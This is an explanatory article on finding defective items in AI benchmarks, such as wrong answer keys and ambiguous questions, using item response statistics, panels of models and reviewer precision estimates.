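SciBench gives the correct answer, 209.1. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, presents the same problem as a multiple-choice question with ten options, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The correct answer is option F, but MMLU-Pro's answer key lists option B, 198.7.

JudgeBench then used MMLU-Pro to test models that judge other models' answers. It sampled several GPT-4o responses to each question and paired one that matched the key with one that did not. For the hawk problem, both responses set up the right integral and then guessed its value. One guessed 198.7, which matched the key, and was labeled the better response. The other guessed 202.7, which is also wrong but closer to the correct value. The item has a Δℓ of 0.252, well above the 0.05 threshold for the hand review.

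Swapping the labels in JudgeBench would reward another wrong answer, so the maintainer has to drop the pair or sample a response that reaches the correct answer, 209.1. The MMLU-Pro answer key also needs correcting, or the next benchmark built from it will have the same error.

All six items that Land and Bikel read from the knowledge part of JudgeBench came from MMLU-Pro. Converting a question from MMLU to MMLU-Pro can also make it ambiguous, even if the answer key stays the same. For example, one question asks how viruses most commonly kill cells. The original MMLU version had four options, and the key was apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death. MMLU-Pro added an option in which the virus replicates rapidly until the cell bursts. Textbooks cite that mechanism about as often as apoptosis, so the new question has two defensible answers.

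### Items with no best answer

Land and Bikel's third group contains items that no key could grade correctly. One JudgeBench item asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10. The product is −80, so the answer is either "undefined" or 4i√5, depending on whether complex numbers are allowed, which the question does not specify. Another item compares two slogans for an environmental charity. In an RM-Bench programming item, the two functions are identical and only the text around them differs.

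Such items could have falling curves if the strong models share a habit, even though a pure matter of taste should split strong and weak models alike. In a MATH item on polar coordinates, options A and C are the same point, typed with and without a space, and the key is C. A model that works out the answer and takes the first option that matches will choose A and fail, while a weak model that guesses will sometimes choose C and pass. This would produce the same curve as a wrong key, but it is only a plausible explanation, as Land and Bikel did not test it.

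These items need different treatment from mislabelled ones. Changing the key from C to A would remove the flag, because the strong models would then pass, but the item would still penalise a correct choice. The maintainer should replace the duplicate option instead. The item with the two slogans can't be repaired and should be removed. Land and Bikel add that such pairs may still be useful for training, where noise averages out over many examples.

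### A reward model that agrees with the wrong labels

A model that agrees with many confirmed wrong labels may have seen them in training, because a wrong label that strong models reject is hard to reproduce by reasoning. Land and Bikel compared the reward models in their panel on the preference items that Δℓ had flagged. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect labels, compared with 38% for its peers.

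Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public data sets, which may overlap with the sources of these benchmarks. It could also have learned patterns in the benchmarks indirectly, if the developers chose data or model versions by their benchmark scores. Land and Bikel could not tell these explanations apart because the training data is not public. The reward models did not show this tendency to favor wrong answer keys on the factual multiple-choice items.

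### Why the precision figures differ

| Items reviewed | Number | Who judged them | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, best of nine benchmarks | 50 | People | 84% |
| Land and Bikel, highest Δℓ | 200 | GPT-5.4 | 95% |
| Land and Bikel, all with Δℓ above 0 | 874 | GPT-5.4 | 81% |
| Land and Bikel, GSM8K and MATH with Δℓ above 0.05 | 19 | People | 100% |
| Land and Bikel, failed by every generative model | 27 | People | 100% |

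These percentages do not rank the methods, because the reviews differ in at least three other respects.

One is the *base rate*, the share of all items that are defective. Let π be the base rate, s the share of defective items that get a flag and t the share of sound items that get one. Then

precision = sπ / (sπ + t(1 − π)).

The earlier estimates from Land and Bikel's data imply s = 56%, t = 0.9% and a base rate of nearly 7%, which together give the 81% precision in the table. With the same s and t, precision would be 55% on a benchmark where 2% of items are defective and 94% on one where 20% are. A method can therefore look much better on one benchmark than on another only because more of the items are defective.

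GSM8K is hard to interpret for this reason. If 30% of its questions are invalid once grading faults count, 50 questions picked at random would contain about 15 invalid ones, and a precision of 32% would be barely better than chance. If only the 9% that Vendrow and colleagues labelled invalid count, the same precision would be more than three times the rate expected by chance. The actual precision may be well above 32%, since the 16 new finds exclude any flagged questions already known to be invalid.

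The base rate of defects also limits how many items a method can usefully flag. The 16 new finds and the 88 earlier ones bring the total to 104 invalid GSM8K questions, or 10.4%. Hu and colleagues' repeated-answer test can find wrong answer keys, as it did for the stapling question, but with one set of models it flagged 28.1% of GSM8K. If the 104 were the only defects, at most 37% of those flags could be right.

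The definition of a defect matters as much. A list of 100 flagged items might contain 60 wrong labels, 35 matters of taste and 5 correct labels. Its precision is 95% if matters of taste count as defects, 60% if they count as sound, and 60/65 = 92% if they are left out. Land and Bikel's 95% figure excludes matters of taste, while their 81% figure counts them as defects. Truong and colleagues' reviewers used a broad definition that included grading faults, obscure questions and the anthem question. A reviewer who accepted only provably wrong keys would have confirmed fewer of the same 450 questions as defective.

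Finally, the reviews covered different shares of the items, which affects the precision a ranking can reach. The 200 items reviewed from the top of Land and Bikel's list were 1% of those they fitted. Reviewing 50 questions covers about 1% of AIR-Bench but 20% of the 252 clinical-knowledge questions in MMLU. If 5% of those 252 were defective, that would be only 13 questions, and even a perfect ranking would have a precision of 26% in its top 50. At the same defect rate, AIR-Bench would have about 285 defective questions, more than enough to fill the top 50.

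The depth of a review also depends on how closely the reviewer reads each item. One RewardBench 2 prompt requires at least ten palindromes of five or more letters. GPT-5.4 accepted the label after reading other models' justifications, which contained miscounts. Land and Bikel counted seven valid palindromes in the preferred response and eight in the leading alternative, which also had better physics. They overturned the verdict, although neither response meets the requirement.

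A maintainer could remove some of this uncertainty by mixing 50 random unflagged items with the 50 flagged ones and not telling reviewers which are which. The same reviewers would then apply the same definition of a defect to both groups, and the comparison would show how much the flags improve on chance. It would be a weaker check on missed defects, because even if reviewers found none in the 50 unflagged items, the true defect rate among unflagged items could still be as high as about 6%. On AIR-Bench, that would be more than 300 questions.

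## How many models are needed

The precision figures so far come from panels of 40 to 114 models, and many maintainers have fewer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a public archive of 10.7 million answers from 444 models, with 11 to 252 models per data set. Whether 11 models are enough depends on luck, on how much the models differ, and on how far down the list a reviewer wants to go.

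### Sound items that look reversed by chance

A sound item has a positive item-rest correlation, but the value computed from a small panel can fall below zero by chance. An approximation by the statistician Ronald Fisher gives the probability. If the true correlation is ρ and the panel has n independent models, then

P(observed correlation < 0) ≈ Φ(−artanh(ρ) × √(n − 3)),

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For ρ = 0.3, artanh(ρ) is 0.31. With 10 models the square root is 2.65, so the probability is Φ(−0.82), or 20.6%. Out of 1,000 sound items, about 206 would look reversed.

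The table gives the expected number of negative correlations among 1,000 sound items.

| True correlation | 10 models | 30 models | 50 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 395 | 301 | 246 | 162 |
| 0.3 | 206 | 54 | 17 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The row that applies depends largely on the item's difficulty. OpenEval computed item-rest correlations for 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. Items with pass rates above 40% had average correlations of 0.47 to 0.59. The average was 0.29 for items with pass rates of 20% to 40%, and 0.06 for harder items. Some of the hardest items may be defective, which would lower their average, but a sound item that few models pass can easily look reversed even with 100 models.

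Fisher's formula is approximate for pass-or-fail data, because it assumes that both quantities follow a normal distribution. It is least accurate for items that nearly every model passes or fails. If each model has a 90% chance of passing an item, there is a 35% chance that all models in a panel of ten pass it, and the correlation is then undefined. With 30 models, that chance is 4%.

Chance also hides defects. With 10 models, an item with a reversed key and a true correlation of −0.3 has the same 20.6% probability of showing a positive correlation.

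### A hundred models from ten families

The table assumes independent models. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they tend to pass and fail the same items. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people per household, and their correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of models in each family and ρ is now the correlation between members of one family. With 10 families of 10 models and a within-family correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18.

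The same 100 models are worth more if they come from more families:

| Families | Models in each | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 20 | 5 | 33 |
| 50 | 2 | 67 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

Adding more models to the same ten families helps very little, because the effective number of models can't exceed 10 / 0.5 = 20, however large the families grow.

This correction is designed for averages, such as an item's pass rate. For an item-rest correlation the loss is usually smaller, because it depends on how similar models in the same family are both in their results on the item and in their scores on the rest. If the within-family correlation is 0.5 for each, the value to use in the formula is roughly 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the 100 models are equivalent to 31 independent ones. If models in the same family have almost identical scores on the rest, the effective number falls back to 18.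 Of 1,000 sound items with a true correlation of 0.3, about 51 would look reversed with 31 effective models and 115 with 18, compared with 1 for 100 independent models.

The stability checks on OpenEval give a rough estimate of the loss in real data. The researchers used 122 models from 17 developers. They first drew 1,000 random samples of 72 models, with replacement, and found that an item's item-rest correlation had an average standard error of 0.0691. If the models were independent, using all 122 would multiply this error by √(72/122), giving 0.0531. They then recalculated the correlations with one developer's models removed at a time, which gave a standard error of 0.0646, about what 82 independent models would give.

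For pass rates, the same comparison gives an effective number of only 38, a larger loss than for correlations, as expected from the argument above. Both numbers are rough, since the developers contributed very different numbers of models (27 Qwen models and 21 from OpenAI, for example) and the researchers describe their standard errors as descriptive summaries. The true effective numbers may be lower, because removing one developer at a time cannot reveal mistakes that models from all developers share.

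Land and Bikel limited the problem by excluding near-duplicate models. The highest remaining correlation between two models' pass-fail records was 0.78, but that number should not be used in the formula. Even unrelated models have correlated records, because both tend to pass the easy items and fail the hard ones. Land and Bikel conclude only that the effective size of their panel is less than 114.

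### Smaller panels on the same benchmarks

To see how precision changes with panel size, Land and Bikel sorted their 114 models by ability and kept every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth one. They refitted the items each time and averaged the results over all possible starting points.

| Models | Precision at 100, Δℓ | Precision at 100, top-10 disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
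| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

Halving the panel made almost no difference. With 29 models, a reviewer checking the 100 top-ranked items would find 10 false alarms instead of 2. With 15, fitting curves no longer had any real advantage over counting how many of the ten best models fail an item. With seven, the count covered the whole panel and did better than fitting curves.

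One reason for the decline is that small panels produce many ties. Seven models can produce at most 2⁷ = 128 different columns of passes and fails. Land and Bikel fitted 19,164 items, so about 150 items would share each column on average, and items with identical columns get identical values of Δℓ. Pass rates also become coarse. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), which used 29 models, the observed pass rates form bands because they can only change in steps of 1/29, or 3.4 percentage points.

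These results probably overstate how well small panels work. Taking every sixteenth model from a list ranked by ability preserves the range from weak to strong, which seven models picked for convenience may lack. Seven sizes of one model family would have that range, but they would share many of the same mistakes.

To find which statistics work best on small tables, Hardy and colleagues ranked a large set of them by AUC in 20 trials per benchmark, each with 50 random models and 200 items. The signed isotonic R² had an average rank of 12.7, and two-parameter discrimination had 19.3. They warn that model-based procedures can become unstable at this size, but two-parameter discrimination still ranked well. Since every statistic in a trial used the same 50 models, the ranks help a maintainer choose a statistic for a small panel, but they don't measure how much accuracy each statistic lost at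 this size.

In a larger experiment, Hardy and colleagues used 5,600 resamples of GSM8K and MMLU, with 8 to 512 items and panels of 40% to 110% of the original size. The signed isotonic R² was the best pairwise statistic overall. If the original panels had 90 and 79 models, as in the study by Truong and colleagues, the smallest resamples had 36 and 32, so the experiment provides no evidence about panels of ten. The largest resamples don't represent bigger panels either, because they contain repeated models. Hardy and colleagues drew models with replacement, and 99 draws from 90 models yield only about 60 different ones.

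The OpenEval results look more reassuring at first. Across the 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, the item-rest correlations from the random samples of 72 models had an average correlation of 0.973 with those from the original panel of 72. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave an average agreement of 0.997 with the full panel, and leaving out OpenAI's 21 models gave 0.988.

Much of that agreement is expected because the sets of models overlap. The original 72 models belong to the pool of 122 from which the researchers drew, and removing one developer leaves at least 95 of the 122. MMLU-Pro items also differ widely in their correlations, so the overall order can be stable while individual values are not. This matters for items near zero, which are the ones a reviewer has to decide about. With a standard error of 0.069, an item whose true correlation is 0.05 would fall below zero about a quarter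 of the time.

### Strong models and different developers

Truong and colleagues added models to the GSM8K panel in ten different random orders and measured precision at 50 as the panel grew. Precision rose with the number of models, and the results varied less between orders.

They then grouped the models by the organisation that developed them. For each number of organisations from 1 to 18, they picked that many at random and included all their models. Precision rose with the number of organisations, and also when they raised the limit on model size or allowed more recent models. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large models, and updating the panel every quarter.

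The curves do not separate the effect of diversity from that of the number of models, because adding an organisation, a larger size class or a later release date also adds models. Ten of the 18 organisations, for example, would supply about 50 of the 90 models on average. Comparing panels of equal size, some from a few organisations and some from many, would separate the two effects better. The family calculation favours using more organisations. If the value in the formula is 0.25, as above, 70 models from ten organisations count as 28 independent ones, and 70 from 18 organisations count as about 41.

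Two of the nine benchmarks in the same study had fewer models than this advice recommends. AIR-Bench had 41 and ThaiExam had 40, compared with 79 to 91 for the other seven. The reviewers still found many real defects in both.

Strong models are worth including because their failures are better evidence of a wrong key. On the earlier four-option item with a = 2 and b = 0, a model at θ = 1 fails 9% of the time if the key is right and 97% of the time if the key is wrong, assuming wrong answers are evenly spread. One failure therefore multiplies the odds of a wrong key by about 11. A model at θ = −2 fails 74% of the time with the right key and 75% with the wrong one, so its failure is almost no evidence either way.

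If 1% of keys are wrong, three independent failures by models at θ = 1 raise the probability of a wrong key to 93%, which is why a panel of 15 models can still produce a useful list. But the calculation treats the item's difficulty as known. Three strong models might fail because the item is hard, so the panel also needs weaker models, whose passes would be evidence against that explanation. The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If the three models are closely related, their failures may provide little more evidence than a single failure.

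### Can repeated runs replace models?

A maintainer with only six models could ask each one every question 20 times. That produces 120 answers per question, but answers from one model are related in the same way as answers from models in one family.

One MMLU question asks which fallacy someone commits by supporting a claim with irrelevant information. The options include "irrelevant conclusion" and "ignoratio elenchi", which are two names for the same fallacy, but only the first is marked correct in the answer key. Hu and colleagues put the question to six Qwen3 models, 20 times each. From weakest to strongest, the models had 20, 0, 20, 19, 0 and 1 answers marked correct. All 120 answers named the right fallacy, but each model almost always stuck to one of the two names.

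The correlation between two answers from the same model is about 0.94 here. Treating each model as a family of 20 answers, the family formula gives an effective number of 120 / (1 + 19 × 0.94) = 6.4. The 114 answers beyond the first from each model therefore add the equivalent of less than half a model. Repeated runs help more when a model's results vary from run to run. On the stapling question, 6 of the weakest model's 20 answers were marked correct, so a single answer would have been a poor guide to its pass rate.

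Hu and colleagues tested whether using fewer models or fewer answers changes which items are flagged. They compared the flags from all six Qwen3 models with those from only three: the weakest, the strongest and one of the four in between. They also kept all six models but used only some of the 20 answers. The table shows the share of items for which the decision to flag or not stayed the same. PopQA and TriviaQA are sets of short factual questions.

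| Benchmark | Items flagged in the full test | Agreement, 3 models × 20 answers | Agreement, 6 models × 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 65.6–75.7% | 80.7% |
| GSM8K | 9% | 93.9–94.8% | 96.7% |
| MATH | 8% | 93.4–93.8% | 95.8% |
| MMLU | 32% | 79.2–84.2% | 91.3% |
| PopQA | 20% | 88.4–90.3% | 95.9% |
| TriviaQA | 25% | 81.7–83.2% | 94.2% |

With 60 answers per item in both reduced designs, six models with 10 answers each reproduced the flags better than three models with 20 each on every benchmark. When cut to five answers each, or 30 per item, the six models still did better than the three on PopQA and TriviaQA and about as well on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, but worse on GPQA. A maintainer with a fixed budget should therefore add models before adding runs.

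The high agreement on GSM8K and MATH is less impressive than it looks. The full test flagged only about 9% of GSM8K items, so a method that flagged nothing would agree with it on about 91%. A panel of three models reached 94% to 95%. On GPQA, where the full test flagged more than half the items, cutting the panel to three models changed the decision on a quarter to a third of items.

A design can agree with the full test and still be inaccurate, because the full test has only six models and many of its flags may be false alarms. The comparison also favours designs that keep all six models, since those designs share the full test's strengths and weaknesses.

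### Short lists, long lists and fitted curves

Land and Bikel reached 90% precision with 29 models, while Truong and colleagues advise using 60 to 80. Part of the difference is the share of known defects each list has to include. Land and Bikel's data contain more than 1,200 labelled defects, so a list of 100 needs only the most obvious ones. GSM8K had 104 known invalid questions, not counting most of the grading faults, so a perfect list of 50 would have to include nearly half of them.

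To see the effect of depth, suppose a benchmark has 950 sound items with a true item-rest correlation of 0.3 and 50 reversed items with a true correlation of −0.3. The reviewer ranks the items by their observed correlations. Fisher's approximation gives the expected number of reversed items in lists of different lengths.

| Independent models | In the top 10 | In the top 50 | Among all items below zero |
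|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 20 | 40 of 236 |
| 30 | 10 | 41 | 47 of 98 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 50 of 51 |

With 30 models, a reviewer who reads only the ten items with the lowest correlations would waste almost no time, but one who reads every item with a negative correlation would find that more than half are sound. In real benchmarks, many defects only flatten an item's curve and many sound items have correlations below 0.3, and both make a longer list less precise. A maintainer with a small panel of models can start with a short list and collect more results before reading further down.

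It takes far more models to measure each item's discrimination accurately. Suppose abilities are known and normally distributed, and an item has a = 1 and b = 0. The standard error of the estimated a is then approximately

1 / √(n × E[θ²P(1 − P)]) = 1 / √(0.144n),

where E is the average over the panel's abilities. With 30 models the standard error is 0.48, and with 100 it is 0.26. A 95% interval from 100 models would run from about 0.5 to 1.5. That is enough to conclude that the curve rises, but not to distinguish this item from one that is half as steep again. Livingston's minimum of 250 responses gives a standard error of 0.17. To bring it down to 0.1, a study would need about 700 independent models, more than OpenEval has in total.

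Estimating the abilities at the same time adds further error. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated the full problem in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial results tables under three item response models. They then checked how well four estimators recovered the known true values: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network method.

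Across 18,000 simulated conditions, no estimator suited every case. Classical estimators could become impractical on large benchmarks, and those that scaled could give unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. A maintainer should therefore be wary of treating a discrimination value estimated from a few dozen models as a fixed property of the item, even if the program gives no warning.

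The shape of the ability distribution matters less for finding reversed items than for fitting complete curves. For example, a panel of 20 equally weak models and 20 equally strong ones gives only two pass rates per item. If the weak models pass an item 60% of the time and the strong ones 10%, that is enough reason to send it to a reviewer, but two pass rates can't determine the four parameters a, b, c and d.

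## Sound items that get flagged and defects that are missed

An item's curve falls when the models that score highest on the other items tend to fail it. A wrong answer key can cause this, but strong models also fail some sound items. Some items with wrong keys have curves that rise normally, and others have no curve.

### Six flags on expert-checked questions

Six of the 874 items to which Land and Bikel gave a positive Δℓ are from GPQA Diamond. They counted all six as false alarms because they assumed every GPQA key is correct. This assumption has some support, since a question entered GPQA Diamond only if two independent experts both answered it correctly, but no specialist rechecked the six keys for the study.

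Land and Bikel suggest that the six items fit the pattern described earlier, in which weak models guess and strong ones choose the same plausible wrong option. GPQA's wrong options are meant to mislead non-experts, and on these items they seem to mislead strong models too. In the item with the highest Δℓ, 0.136, a newly discovered molecule exists in several forms, and the question is what a chemist should do before simulating how it binds to a target. The keyed answer is to combine computer predictions with preliminary laboratory tests. The leading alternative is to analyse every form and prioritise those whose physical and chemical properties look most promising. A reader without training in drug discovery can't tell which is better.

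The item with the second-highest Δℓ may really be defective. The question is about the "most common" sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics. The key lists two, and the strong models tend to add a third. The question may have no fixed answer, like the medical questions about the "second most common" cause of something.

The six flagged items are 3.6% of the 165 GPQA items. In the multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH, only 26 of 6,157 fitted items (0.4%) had a positive Δℓ. False alarms are therefore probably most common on hard questions with carefully written wrong options.

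A tempting wrong option and a wrong key produce the same falling curve, so a reviewer has to consider how common each is in the benchmark. If an expert picks the keyed option 70% of the time when the key is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, two experts independently picking it multiplies the odds that the key is right by 49. Because experts validated GPQA's items in this way, a flagged GPQA item deserves less suspicion than a flagged GSM8K item with the same Δℓ.

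A maintainer can send the few flagged items to specialists or wait for stronger models. If a key is right, later models should start to pass the item, and its curve will rise at the high-ability end. Waiting for stronger models stops working as a test once the benchmark's answers leak into training data, because a model can then pass by reproducing a memorized key.

### Items that need a second skill

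A trade-off between skills can make sound items look reversed, as in the earlier example with chemistry and programming. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found such trade-offs in the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differ by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy is better at ordering adjectives and Smaug is better at logic puzzles with three objects.

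An ordinary two-parameter fit with positive slopes cannot represent this, because it gives the model with the higher ability a higher chance of passing every item. The latent space item response model, or LSIRM, adds a term for each pair of model and item:

log-odds of a pass = θ + β − distance.

Here β is the item's easiness, and the distance is measured on a two-dimensional map that the fit estimates along with θ and β. Suppose an item has β = 0, one model has θ = 1 and is at distance 2 from the item, and another has θ = 0.5 and is at distance 0.5. Their log-odds of passing are −1 and 0, so the stronger model passes 27% of the time and the weaker one 50%.

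On the fitted map, items often lie near others with the same correct answer. The Navigation task, for example, splits into two clusters, one with the 145 items whose answer is "No" and one with the 105 whose answer is "Yes". A habit of answering "Yes" can thus act like a second skill. Some invented numbers show how this could mislead a reviewer:

| Model | Knows the answer | Says "Yes" when unsure | Passes "Yes" items | Passes "No" items | Overall |
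|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 90% | 91% | 19% | 49% |
| Strong | 50% | 20% | 60% | 90% | 77% |

The strong model is far more capable, yet it passes the "Yes" items less often. In a panel of such models, all 105 "Yes" items would look reversed, even though their answer keys are right.

A reviewer can catch this by checking whether the flagged items share a keyed answer. The maintainer can also change how the benchmark scores answers. Luo and colleagues found that items with the same answer clustered more strongly when the evaluation compared the probabilities of option labels such as A and B than when it compared the full text of the options. When they fitted a version of LSIRM with a separate effect for each model and each correct answer, the clustering weakened, but distinct differences between models remained.

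More flexible fits can hide wrong keys. LSIRM can place a wrongly keyed item close to the weak models and far from the strong ones. This improves the fit, but the item then looks like one that suits weak models and no longer stands out as a possible error.

A second skill can also flatten an item's curve. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fits several abilities at once to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, the fit found two main abilities, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. Scores on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias that developers usually group with safety tests, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and at −0.06 with safety. One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias but also requires a model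 to keep track of who did what. In a table of results from mostly jailbreak tests, many BBQ items would probably have nearly flat curves and look defective.

The two abilities also helped predict individual results. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out passes and fails, compared with 70% for a rule that used only each model's average on the benchmark. The models in the study all date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different abilities.

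### The same item in another language or panel

If discrimination depended only on the item, it should stay roughly the same when the item is translated. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* using MGSM, which has the same 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They gave the problems to 102 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and fitted two-parameter curves separately for each language.

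Item discrimination barely agreed between languages. The average rank correlation was 0.10, and individual pairs ranged from −0.07 (English and Japanese) to 0.28 (German and Russian). Difficulty agreed much better, with an average correlation of 0.48.

Noise in the estimates explains only part of the disagreement. When the researchers split the panel in half and fitted each half separately in the same language, the two sets of discriminations correlated at 0.61. By the Spearman-Brown formula, discriminations from two full panels of that kind would correlate at about 2 × 0.61 / (1 + 0.61) = 0.76, far above 0.10.

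The result is less direct evidence about reversed items, because Dhar and colleagues allowed only positive slopes. A wrongly keyed item could therefore only appear nearly flat, and they could not test whether an item whose success rate falls with ability in English does the same in Thai. Larger models may also behave more consistently across languages than the small ones in this panel.

Translations can still help a reviewer interpret a flag. The answer to an MGSM problem is a number, so a wrong key is usually wrong in all 11 languages. An item that looks suspicious only in Telugu is more likely to have a translation problem than a wrong key. If it looks suspicious in most languages, a wrong key is more likely, though strong models could also be misreading the problem the same way in each language.

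Changing the models can affect which items are flagged as much as changing the language. The repeated-answer test of Hu and colleagues flagged 3.8% of GSM8K with its Qwen2.5 models but 28.1% with its mixed set. The questions and keys were the same, so at least 24.3% of the items were flagged with the mixed set but not with the Qwen2.5 models. For MATH, the rates stayed between 4% and 8% across three sets of models. Hu and colleagues list defects, specialised models and scoring artefacts as possible causes of a flag. Specialised models and scoring artefacts have more opportunity to cause flags in a mixed set, because model families differ in their strengths and answer formats.

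On GPQA, all three sets flagged between 48% and 58% of the items. It is unlikely that half of an expert-written benchmark is defective. More likely, these models, none of which is near the frontier, can't solve many of the questions, and each tends to repeat one guess per question. When a weaker model's usual guess happens to match the key and a stronger model's doesn't, 20 answers from each make the weaker model's higher score look highly significant.

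Reviewers could start with items that two quite different panels of models both flag. On GSM8K, at most 38 of every 1,000 items could be flagged with both the Qwen2.5 and mixed panels, so the list would be short. It would also leave out real defects that only one panel reveals, such as an answer key that matches a mistake made only by models from one family.

### When a stronger model is not a safer one

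We can reasonably expect better models to pass more items on a mathematics benchmark, but on a safety benchmark that depends on what "better" means. For example, Truong and colleagues found that models that did not recognize the slang word "bird" in the AIR-Bench item did better on it, so knowing more English made a model more likely to fail. The reviewer classified the question as ambiguous, and rewriting the request in plain English would remove the problem.

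Other items are deliberately scored so that a model does well by refusing or by not knowing the answer. Ai2's analysis scores WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, this way, and WMDP scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. If a maintainer combined WMDP with a large set of reasoning questions in one results table, nearly all the WMDP items would have falling curves, although the scoring works as intended.

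Safety tests can also conflict. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave eight safety benchmarks to 192 models and estimated each model's ability on each one. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation in these estimates, while three, which the researchers called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

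HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward a model for refusing harmful requests, ranked models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more of the harmful requests tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

Suppose a maintainer pools these three benchmarks. After the researchers' filtering, they have 296 + 438 = 734 items with harmful requests and 1,318 with harmless ones. Assume for simplicity that two items of the same kind have a covariance of 1 and two of opposite kinds have a covariance of −0.72. The sums are then

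- for a harmful request: 734 − 0.72 × 1,318 = −215
- for a harmless request: 1,318 − 0.72 × 734 = +790.

All 734 harmful requests would look reversed, only because OR-Bench-Hard has more items.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this by fitting each benchmark separately. That doesn't help when one benchmark contains both kinds of request. For example, 250 of WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts are harmless, and the maintainer would have to separate them from the rest before fitting.

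Separate fits can also hide wrong labels. In one RM-Bench item, a user asks how to beat their wife in checkers. The response labelled better refuses to help. The other misreads the question as one about domestic violence but also offers some help with the game. Land and Bikel's method flagged the item, with a Δℓ of 0.103. Only about an eighth of the items that set their ability scale were about safety, so a high θ in their fit mostly reflects general competence.

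In a benchmark that rewards only refusals, a high θ would reflect strictness. The strictest models would also refuse the checkers question and pass, so the item's curve would rise and the item would look sound. A maintainer can look for such over-cautious labels by using ability estimates from other benchmarks, as Land and Bikel in effect did. But this method would also flag nearly all of WMDP, so the maintainer first has to decide whether more capable models should pass the items.

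### Very easy and very hard items

An item can have a correlation or slope close to zero because nearly all models get the same result. With 100 models ranked from weakest to strongest, an item that the top 50 pass and the rest fail has a correlation with rank of 0.87. If only the strongest model passes, or only the weakest fails, the correlation is 0.17. Each of these last two items separates the models as well as any item with its pass rate could, but a reviewer who sorts by correlation would place both among the suspicious ones. If the only failure is a careless mistake by a model in the middle of the ranking, the correlation is practically zero.

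If every model above some ability level passes an item and every model below it fails, the item's slope a, or discrimination, has no finite best value, and the estimate depends on the analyst's limits or priors. To measure how unstable these estimates can be, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted results on the harmful-request benchmark AdvBench from half of their models and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination. In a fit to the other half, these items kept only 28% of that discrimination. With priors on the item parameters, they kept 68%.

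The two measures of discrimination can therefore disagree at the extremes. Crichton and Krishnamurthi (2024), in *Profiling Programming Language Learning*, compared them on quiz questions that they added to an online Rust textbook. For each question, they computed the correlation with readers' overall scores and the discrimination from a three-parameter fit. More than 62,000 people answered the questions over 13 months.

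The two measures correlated at 0.90 among questions of medium difficulty, but at 0.60 in the tenth of questions at one end of the difficulty range and at 0.01 in the tenth at the other end. Each tenth has only about 22 questions, so the true value of the last correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, which is still far below 0.90.

The lowest correlation for any question in the quiz was 0.06. Some of the questions with low correlations were sound. In six of the 20 with the lowest correlations, readers had to notice that a program would not compile because of a type error. None of the 20 with the highest correlations took this form. Other questions had a real weakness, such as a hard one with low fitted discrimination, where the most common wrong answer included an option that a Rust programmer could reasonably defend.

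A reviewer can reduce false alarms by setting aside items with only a handful of passes or fails and reading the few unusual responses instead. But in a free-response benchmark, nearly every model fails an item with a wrong answer key, so this group will include many of the wrong keys.

### Items that every model fails

Land and Bikel's fit excluded 27 items because every generative model failed them. They read these items and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be subjective.

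Most of the 22 come from the hard chat setting of RM-Bench, where a one-sentence response is supposed to beat a detailed one. One user asks how to make escargot. The preferred response is a one-sentence summary, while the other gives ingredients, measurements, an oven temperature and a baking time. Another user asks for a podcast script, and the preferred response is a sentence about what the script should cover rather than a script with dialogue.

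Four of the 22 are versions of one mathematics problem, finding the value of 1 + 2/(3 + 4/5). All four preferred responses first miswrite the expression as 1 + 2/3 + 4/5, but then work from the correct expression and reach the right answer, 29/19. Three of the five subjective items are also mathematics problems, in which both responses reach the same answer and differ only in presentation.

All 27 came from a benchmark in which a model chooses the best of two or four responses. With so few options, unanimous disagreement with the key is strong evidence that the key is wrong. Unanimous failure is much weaker evidence in a free-response benchmark, because all models also fail a question that is too hard. For these benchmarks, the reviewer needs the models' answers as well as the results table. If 90 of 100 models give the same "wrong" answer, the key may be wrong, but if their answers are scattered,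 the question is probably hard. Models can also agree because they share a misconception, and an agent's attempt at a long task seldom ends in a single answer to compare.

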